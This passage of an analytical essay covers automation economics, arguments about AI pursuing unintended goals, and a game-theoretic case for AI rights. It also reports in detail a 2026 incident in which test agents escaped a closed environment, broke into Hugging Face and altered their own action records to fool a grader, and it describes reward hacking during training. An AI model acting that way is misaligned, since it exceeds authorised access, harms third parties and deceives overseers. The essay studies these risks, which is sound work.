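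The companies therefore automate more than is good for their own profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that each further task is harder to automate than the one before. At one of the rates they use for this rise in difficulty, each of the seven companies automates 65 percent of its tasks, although they would all make the most profit if they all stopped at 35 percent. At 65 percent, they get only about a quarter of the extra profit that automation could have brought them, and workers are worse off too.

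Even a company that foresees the problem has reason to replace its workers, because its rivals' layoffs would reduce its sales anyway, and keeping its workers would leave it with higher costs. More competition makes the problem worse, since each company then bears a smaller share of the damage from its own layoffs. A mediocre AI can be especially harmful. Suppose it costs $80 a day and takes no effort to install. Each company still gains by replacing everyone, because it saves $20 a day per worker and loses only $5 in sales. But once every company does this, each also loses sales from its rivals' layoffs and ends up $15 a day worse off per position than if none had.

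Falling wages would not solve the problem. They make AI less tempting, but they also leave the workers who keep their jobs with less to spend. The problem reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, because layoffs then increase demand and companies automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers in past mass layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They favour a tax on each automated task, which would make a company pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

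The basic model's most doubtful assumption is that the companies' owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it, the excess automation shrinks but does not disappear. In a whole economy, however, the money a company saves on wages goes to somebody. Shareholders may spend it on holidays or invest it in data centres, and both create jobs. Spending could move from supermarkets to builders without falling overall, and if it does fall, a central bank can cut interest rates. The model is more convincing about a sudden wave of layoffs in industries that sell mainly to workers than about a permanent shortage of customers.

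## The objection that AI may pursue goals of its own

Economic models of displacement generally assume that AI does what its owners want, but critics of the extension view doubt this. They can accept that a language model gets all its abilities from human writing and still argue that this does not determine which goals it pursues.

Proponents of this objection argue that training can leave a system with an aim nobody specified, and that making the system more intelligent would not necessarily correct that aim. They also argue that almost any aim gives a capable system reason to gather resources and keep running, and that people have strong incentives to let such systems act without supervision.

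### What counts as a goal

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, define an AI's goals by its behaviour. It has a goal if its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, since it turns when the aircraft turns. Sokolowski's question of whether machines will ever want anything is serious, but a machine can pursue a goal in this sense and achieve it, as the missile does when it hits the aircraft, without wanting anything.

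Translation software that occasionally garbles a diplomat's threat is unreliable, but it isn't pursuing a goal. It would be pursuing one if it softened every threat, however the diplomat worded it, and found new ways to do so after its developers had blocked the old ones.

### Aims that nobody specified

Engineers shape a modern AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour during training, not by writing a goal into it directly. The system may therefore end up with any aim that would have earned those rewards.

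Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, a problem engineers call "reward misspecification". Researchers trained an AI to race a boat in the video game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. They wanted it to finish the race, but it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same balloons over and over. Another team wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it based on the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down instead of stacking it.

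An AI can also learn the wrong aim from the right reward, which engineers call "goal misgeneralization". In a simple game called Monster Gridworld, researchers wanted an AI to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also pick up shields to protect itself. There were many monsters during training, so collecting shields was useful. When the researchers moved the AI to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though it no longer needed them. An AI that wanted only apples and one that wanted both apples and shields would have behaved much the same during training, so the rewards did not distinguish between them.

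Salib and Goldstein compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favours traits that help pass on genes, yet people want food, comfort and many other things for their own sake. People use contraception even though most of them know that sex evolved for reproduction.

These are small examples, and the boat's failure was obvious to anyone watching. It is more worrying when the wrong aim looks like the right one in every test. Suppose a company rewards an accounting agent whenever the books balance. The agent might learn to find errors or to invent entries that cancel them out, and an inspector who checks only the totals would approve of both.

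### Intelligence and goals

A more intelligent AI might well realise that going round in circles is a poor way to race, and even know exactly what its developers had meant, but knowing this would not necessarily make it do what they wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis.

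Some philosophers reply that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved by it. Sokolowski's claim that thinking changes what people want also counts against the view that reason is only a means to fixed goals. But these ideas are reassuring only if an AI's reasoning would change its goals in ways that are good for people, and neither philosophy nor engineering gives us much reason to count on that.

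The thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because it implies only that a brilliant system could have either terrible or excellent goals. Any reason to expect terrible goals has to come from how developers train AI and what they reward.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever they were ultimately trying to do. By this argument, even a system with a harmless goal could be dangerous. Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence".

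An AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible would find more of them with more computers. It would find none after someone switched it off, and few if someone gave it a different goal. So it has reason to acquire computers and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal. These are autonomous goals, because nobody asked the AI to pursue them. Salib and Goldstein therefore think the problem would remain even if developers could give an AI exactly the final goal they intended.

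The strength of an AI's reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off depends on its task. An AI searching for primes can always use another computer, because there are infinitely many primes to find. An AI translating one letter would gain little from a data centre, and it would probably finish before anyone wanted to switch it off. To have a reason to resist, the AI must also be able to foresee that people might stop it. Developers could try to train a system to be willing to stop when told, but they would have to use rewards, so it might again learn something slightly different from what they intended. Some models have already resisted replacement in tests, though how much such tests reveal is disputed.

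### Why tools become agents

The obvious precaution is to build AI that only gives advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed such a "tool AI" and compared it to Google Maps. The software works out a route and displays it, and the driver can ignore the route if it is wrong.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools in the market, since a trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which experiments and calculations to run learns faster than one that takes whatever data people give it.

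AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* adds that turning a good planning tool into an agent takes very little work. Someone only has to tell it to keep thinking of and carrying out actions that would make an outcome more likely. Even if most companies were content with tools, a few people would build agents for reasons of their own.

Companies now sell agents openly, so Gwern was right on this point. But language models surprised many people who worried about AI. The models could discuss almost any subject long before they could do much on their own, and they showed little sign of any drive to do so. This is some evidence that knowledge and skill don't automatically come with independent goals. It is less reassuring about how people will use the models, since programmers began connecting them to command lines and web browsers almost as soon as they could.

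The thought experiment *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* goes further and imagines an agent arising from a model that nobody meant to be an agent. The model only predicts text, has no wants or memory, and can manage about ten seconds of coherent thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. He asks for a better way, and the model outputs a few lines of code that would prompt it for ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs.

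That code is a crude agent whose goal is to make paperclips. The model produced it because it was optimised to give good answers, not because it wanted to act in the world. An agent is a good answer to the question of how to get something done. In the story, the user reads the code and decides not to run it. If he had run it, the programs might have coordinated and improved themselves until he could no longer control them.

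The later part of the story is speculative, since it would require a great deal of hastily written code to work. But the first step is now ordinary, because many programmers run model-written code without reading all of it. The safety of a model without goals therefore depends on what people do with its answers.

### Replies to the objection

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies that algorithms can have goals of their own. A living cell makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it alive, and these parts help to make one another, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is acting on its own behalf, although it has no thoughts or intentions. People give an algorithm its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and even some autonomy, such as choosing between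 tasks, but holds that they always act for somebody else. He expects this to remain true however large the systems become, because he thinks agency depends on how a system is organised.

Jaeger is probably right that computers have no inborn drive to survive, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't need one. The prime-finder has reason to avoid being switched off simply because it can't find primes afterwards. Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals come from outside is true of the boat in CoastRunners only in a limited sense, because people chose the reward but not the circling it led to. He can answer that the circling still resulted from people's instructions, but they wanted the boat to finish the race.

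Accepting a biological view of agency doesn't remove the danger either. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees that today's systems pursue only goals that people assign, and doubts that intelligence by itself motivates anything. But he points out that evolution produced agency in bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced intelligence. He fears machines that seek energy and reproduce, because they could spread like zebra mussels without being intelligent. He would prohibit machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings, and audit the energy use of digital systems for signs of unexpected agency. He offers no evidence that such machines exist, but the possibility shows that a very harmful machine could meet Jaeger's standard.

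Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether highly capable AI needs to be an agent with broad, long-term goals. In 2019 he proposed that it could instead consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and running time. One service might translate contracts, another check the translations, and a third train better translation models. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, but no service would have much to gain by resisting shutdown once its job was done.

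Drexler's design, which divides AI into many separate services, is attractive partly because engineers already like to build software from parts they can test separately. Critics answer that a customer can connect the services and give them a standing order, such as to keep raising profits. The combined system may then steer towards an outcome that none of its parts has as a goal, as the paperclip programs did. One large agent may also be cheaper to run than a hundred services that constantly pass work to one another. Drexler may well be right that AI can be built from separate services, but companies may still choose to build single agents.

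Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts most of the objection about AI agents but denies that we have to build them. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to change anything. It could help researchers and also check the actions of other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the safeguards around the agent would block the action if that chance was too high.

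The paperclip story also raises a problem for this proposal, because the most accurate answer to a question about how to achieve a goal may be a plan or program that is dangerous to carry out. Using the system mainly as a guard avoids some of this problem, but it then protects people only from agents whose owners have installed it. Bengio has also argued, with Michael Cohen and others, for laws that limit the development of dangerously capable agents. His proposal probably needs such laws, because without them Gwern's argument about competition applies to it too.

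Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that a capable AI would get the power to do catastrophic harm so easily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. An AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. If it tended to grab resources or follow instructions too literally, its owners would find out early, and it would fail commercially. People can also limit an agent's permissions, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down, much as Archer and Wiltsche recommend, without first solving the problem of which goals it pursues.

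This seems the most useful reply in the near term because it doesn't depend on a theory of what an agent is. But good behaviour in minor tasks may be poor evidence of how a system will behave in important ones. The AI in Monster Gridworld looked sensible until its surroundings changed. A system capable of strategic reasoning might also behave well because people were still deciding whether to trust it. And a company losing to a rival may skip some of the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run. Their argument depends as much on companies and regulators as on machines, so it could hold in aviation but not in online advertising.

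### Whether conflicting goals lead to conflict

Even if some AI systems end up with goals that conflict with ours, they may not fight us. People with conflicting goals trade with one another every day. But Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes peace with such systems difficult.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent, a replacement with 80 percent overlap would be much more valuable to the owner, who therefore has good reason to switch off the current AI or retrain it. The AI then has reason to stop the owner first, along with anyone likely to take the owner's side, such as the police. Threats of punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

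Salib and Goldstein consider AI strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not strong enough to be sure of winning. They treat humanity and AI as two players that each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means permanently disabling the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
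|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and humans are in the same position. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

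The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on their relative sizes. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would have reason to break an existing peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A law against switching AI systems off might not prevent conflict. In the model, humans bound by such a law would exploit the AI instead, keeping 3,500 for themselves and leaving it 1,500. The AI would accept this because fighting would bring it only 1,000. But the arrangement would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so the two shares would have to total more than 4,000. The AI might also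 expect humans to repeal the law, because every protection they gave it would leave them with less.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. Companies already have these rights, though nobody thinks companies are conscious. An AI could, for example, agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce that agreement, but not a general promise not to overthrow humanity, because the courts might not survive a successful overthrow.

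In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained from a successful surprise attack. Fines could also start to deter an AI that has property to lose. The proposal does not extend to every human right. Salib and Goldstein think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy would make people less safe, since an AI might use them to become much more powerful very quickly or to hide what it could do.

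In this model, trade makes peace possible but not certain. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking. If trade would eventually be worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should choose it only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade were worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help by giving both sides a shared expectation of what each will do.

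Both sides must also care about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their simple model and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but more trades are not always enough. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never passes 5,000, however long trade continues. With one trade a day, the value of a trade falls by about 20 percent a year. An AI that saw a one-in-five chance each year of humans cancelling its rights would therefore have no reason to wait. The problem would be much smaller with thousands of trades a day, which is closer to what Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

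### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein themselves raise the most serious objection to the proposal. If people have nothing to offer, the AI has no reason to trade with them. People could sell it land and computers, but only until it had what it wanted. After that, peace would depend on how valuable human work was to the AI.

Comparative advantage might preserve some of that value, depending on which resource is scarce, as in Smith's argument about jobs. If the prime-finder were short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip to find primes. If it were short of energy, which people need too, it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

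The model overstates the value of trade to an AI that could keep producing things after winning a war, because it treats 5,000 as everything the winner will ever get. Suppose the AI could produce 2 by itself in the time that one trade would bring it 3. Each trade would then bring it only 1 more than working alone, and trade would take 5,000 rounds instead of 1,667 to make up for the rewards of an attack. If the AI could produce 3 by itself, trade would never catch up. Trade can therefore be the better choice only if people are more useful to the AI than whatever it could do with their resources.

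Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But an AI might replace its human trading partners by copying itself, which neither community could do to the other.

The peaceful outcome also depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack than to complete it. Expecting that, each would have reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. A reliable forecast that AI would stop needing people in 2040 could therefore lead to conflict long before then.

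## Evidence on the limits and the goals of current AI

We can check two claims of the extension view against how models behaved in 2026. Archer and Wiltsche predict that AI will fail when it has to combine concepts in a new way. They also think the danger comes from badly governed systems, not from the models' own aims. The 2026 results count heavily against the first claim and are more mixed on the second.

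### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how far AI falls short of human learning. The games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve every game.

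The games suit Archer and Wiltsche's theory well because playing them requires "reliably tracking objects through change" and reasoning in unfamiliar situations, both of which their summary for Microsoft Research lists among the things that are still difficult for AI.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent under one test harness and 99.9 percent under another. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with its developer's memory features.

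| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

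OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory with Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Changing two memory settings would not remove a permanent inability to form new conceptual relations, so some of the earlier failures were probably failures to remember. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which Astra cannot yet do reliably.

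Astra's notes are also hard to explain as the continuation of familiar text. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. In a separate trial where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Within these games, experience corrected Astra's expectations, contrary to Archer and Wiltsche's claim that experience corrects people's expectations but not a model's.

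With the better memory, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need to explore much more than people do.

The games are still much simpler than the world. Their rules are fixed, each has a definite goal, and Astra could record positions as exact coordinates. A person looking for a cup in a dim kitchen has no such coordinates. Companies can also practise on the games ARC Prize has made public. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. Before any model came close to a perfect score, it had said that such a score would not prove general intelligence.

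### Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts

A new theorem is better evidence of new conceptual relations than a solved game, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely produced. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

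OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), at the end of November the number withdrawn was still three, and about 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without a Lean version.

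Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises but, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains, not that the result is new or that the question mattered. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This takes time, and few specialists have done it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the panel called publication the start of a process.

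It would therefore be wrong to say that AI has solved 372 open problems, but the case against the first claim doesn't require that many. If the proofs with a Lean version are correct and most of their results are new, the model has found well over a hundred previously unknown relations between mathematical ideas.

The same model had already produced OpenAI's most famous result. In September the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict an infinite speed. Scientific American reported that the company's check in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, but OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the model extended a human idea, much as the extension view would predict.

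A defender of that view can say something similar about other results. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also claimed progress on long-standing open problems. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credited the model with "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument creative and elementary.

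However, Archer and Wiltsche predicted that AI would fail to combine known ideas in a new way. Someone who describes these proofs as mere recombination has therefore conceded that the gap is closing, at least in mathematics. She could set a higher standard and say that AI will never introduce a concept that becomes indispensable to mathematicians, though most human mathematicians never introduce one either. Nothing in the manuscripts shows that AI can do this, and it would take years to see whether people adopt a definition introduced in one of them.

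Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. The mathematicians' suspicion bears on Sokolowski's doubt that a machine could draw a distinction nobody had made before.

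The manuscripts work less well as an extension of human thought. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. People can learn that a result is true from a correct proof no one can follow, but such a proof does little to help them understand why.

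### Where the models still fail

Models from 2026 also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than a thousand very long records of other agents' work. One of their AI assistants left a large part of the data out of a chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and it once described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The researchers think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, although no team of people could have read so much in the six days available.

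Lee had a similar experience when she asked ChatGPT about the mathematical manuscripts. It called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". One of OpenAI's models, either ChatGPT or the research model, therefore made a serious mistake and stated it with confidence.

The agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied made the most wasteful mistake. They were taking a test of hacking skill and had worked out the answers within hours, by a method the rules did not allow. They concluded from a published paper about the test that an automated grader would read their records and disqualify them. There was no such check, so they could have handed in the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected.

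This fits Archer and Wiltsche's explanation of hallucination rather well, since the agents trusted a text about the world without checking it. But they also ran experiments to learn how the grader worked, and one revealed part of the command that started the grader. They seem to have failed because they judged poorly what to check first, which people often do too.

Archer and Wiltsche's claim about models that process images is harder to assess because their summary gives no results from 2026 models. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle it, since the games contain only simple figures. A good test would use ordinary rooms and tools and check whether the model notices that a shelf is about to tip or that a lid does not fit its jar.

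Tests like these are better at refuting a claim about what AI cannot do than at showing that it understands. One success refutes a flat prediction of failure, if the model had not seen the answer in training. A failure is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, since it may disappear with a better memory or a later model. We cannot learn from any score whether a model grasps a stable object in the way Husserl thought people do. Someone may still hold that it does not, but if a model can learn strange games and prove theorems without that grasp, we can infer little from its absence about which work AI will be unable to do.

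### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on the second claim comes from the incident that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were investigating. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. The tests ran in a closed environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

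The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to message one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They got out onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its working systems and copied four private collections of code. Most of them seem to have been trying to find out how the test was graded. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

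There is a good case that this was a failure of configuration and supervision. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them are probably impossible. These tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in. OpenAI appears to have given problems with no honest solution to very persistent systems and left those systems running for days.

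OpenAI also had warnings. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. In late June a monitoring tool flagged a test of the same kind, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI resumed testing after two days of repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

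Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). He described it as mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

Supervision explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. They had been told to use one specified flaw in one program and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in anyway. No person had asked for access to Hugging Face or for a way to deceive the grader, so both were autonomous goals in this report's terms. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

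Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts at the test, because the results might help the others. This is hard to explain if the agents only wanted to pass. Many of these volunteers did think they had already disqualified themselves. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But others shared discoveries that were of no use to them, and Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any agents use the group's work without contributing.

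Omohundro's argument that advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources has mixed support. AI assistants classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack and found that 66 aimed to get shared infrastructure or login details that might be useful later. That looks like acquiring resources, though nobody checked the classifications carefully. The volunteers, however, did not protect themselves. Perhaps they put the group's success ahead of their own, just as a system searching for prime numbers would give up one of its computers to keep a thousand running.

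### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The agents in July behaved partly like agents that are merely badly supervised and partly like agents with an aim of their own. We would expect a badly supervised agent to stop when it understands that something is off limits, have nothing to hide, and behave well when its task is reasonable. We would expect an agent with its own aim to persist against instructions, conceal what it is doing, and pursue the same aim in different settings.

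The agents persisted against written instructions, but OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so nobody ordered them to stop. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether they would have resisted a direct order. When OpenAI closed the first message board in early July, agents in later tests found another way to communicate. These were new agents, not the earlier ones resisting the closure, but blocking one route had not removed the tendency. Ethical doubts sometimes held the agents back. One refused to take part in the attack at all. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access, but the agents decided against it because it might amount to manipulating a real person.

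At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small false entries, all apparently tests of the technique. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, an agent that explained this concealment was trying to deceive the automated grader, not a person. The agents also discussed it openly in their written reasoning, which an agent plotting against its developers would have had good reason to hide first. The finding is less reassuring because the investigators needed Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records for them, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

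The strongest evidence for an aim that carries over between settings comes from OpenAI's review of how it trained the research model. One agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that had no control for this. It took over the computer it was working on and changed the time directly, and training rewarded that too. Both cases have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had set one task carelessly and left the other without an honest solution. But cheating and probing of this kind became more common as training went on. Salib and Goldstein describe this process, in which a system rewarded for one thing learns to aim at another.

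The two readings therefore describe different stages of the same failure. Careless task design rewarded the agents for getting round obstacles, so they learned to do it, and lax supervision then let them do it on a large scale. They may have learned something closer to a habit than a lasting ambition. OpenAI reports that models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. That supports Archer and Wiltsche's advice about safeguards, but it also means that the safeguards were suppressing a tendency already in the model.

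Outside investigators have not yet examined the questions that would do most to settle the matter. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that such inquiries ask whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, as well as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards, which makes it less likely that one company's mistakes fully explain the behaviour. A useful experiment would give the same models tasks they can solve honestly, with an easy way to get extra access they don't need. If they took that access anyway, an impossible task could not be the reason.

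OpenAI has since built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI says that, without their usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Since the safeguards don't explain the improvement, the company must have changed the model's dispositions, at least in situations like those tested. But OpenAI sells the model, and it also designed and ran the test. A model can also learn to respect limits in one kind of test without learning to respect them in general, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra will behave elsewhere.

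## Whether people still add something when AI is better alone

When an AI system is better than every person at a task, a person might still improve its results by catching mistakes it misses, but can also change right answers to wrong ones. Many companies and regulators require a person to approve an AI's decisions, on the assumption that this improves them.

### When a supervisor helps

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the formal test for team complementarity. If L is the error made on a given set of cases, a person and an AI pass the test when

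L(team) < the smaller of L(person) and L(AI)

The team therefore has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Many studies compare it only with the person alone. The customer support study, for example, did not test the AI assistant by itself.

A supervisor improves an AI's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose an AI assesses 100 insurance claims and gets 90 right. Its supervisor corrects 5 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrides 9 correct answers, so together they get 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right. If she would have got only 80 right by herself, the AI has helped her, but the company would make fewer mistakes using the AI alone.

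This supervisor overrides half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, so she is five times as likely to step in when it is wrong. But the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so she would have to be more than nine times as likely to step in when it is wrong to improve on its score. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. At her current override rates, she would raise the score of an AI that is right 70 percent of the time to 78 percent, but lower the score of one that is right 99 percent of the time to about 90 percent.

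Some mistakes also cost more than others. If each error she corrects would have cost the company $10,000 and each wrong override costs $1,000, she saves $50,000 and loses $9,000. The team then fails the test when measured by accuracy but passes when measured in dollars, as long as she would lose more working alone. A supervisor is therefore most useful where she can prevent a few disasters, even if she adds some minor mistakes.

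### Between helping and being better alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes her own estimate, sees the AI's, and combines the two. She might be a hotel manager forecasting next month's bookings. Each estimate is an average of separate pieces of evidence, such as last year's figures or news of a local festival. The more evidence an estimate draws on, the more precise it is. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the manager already has.

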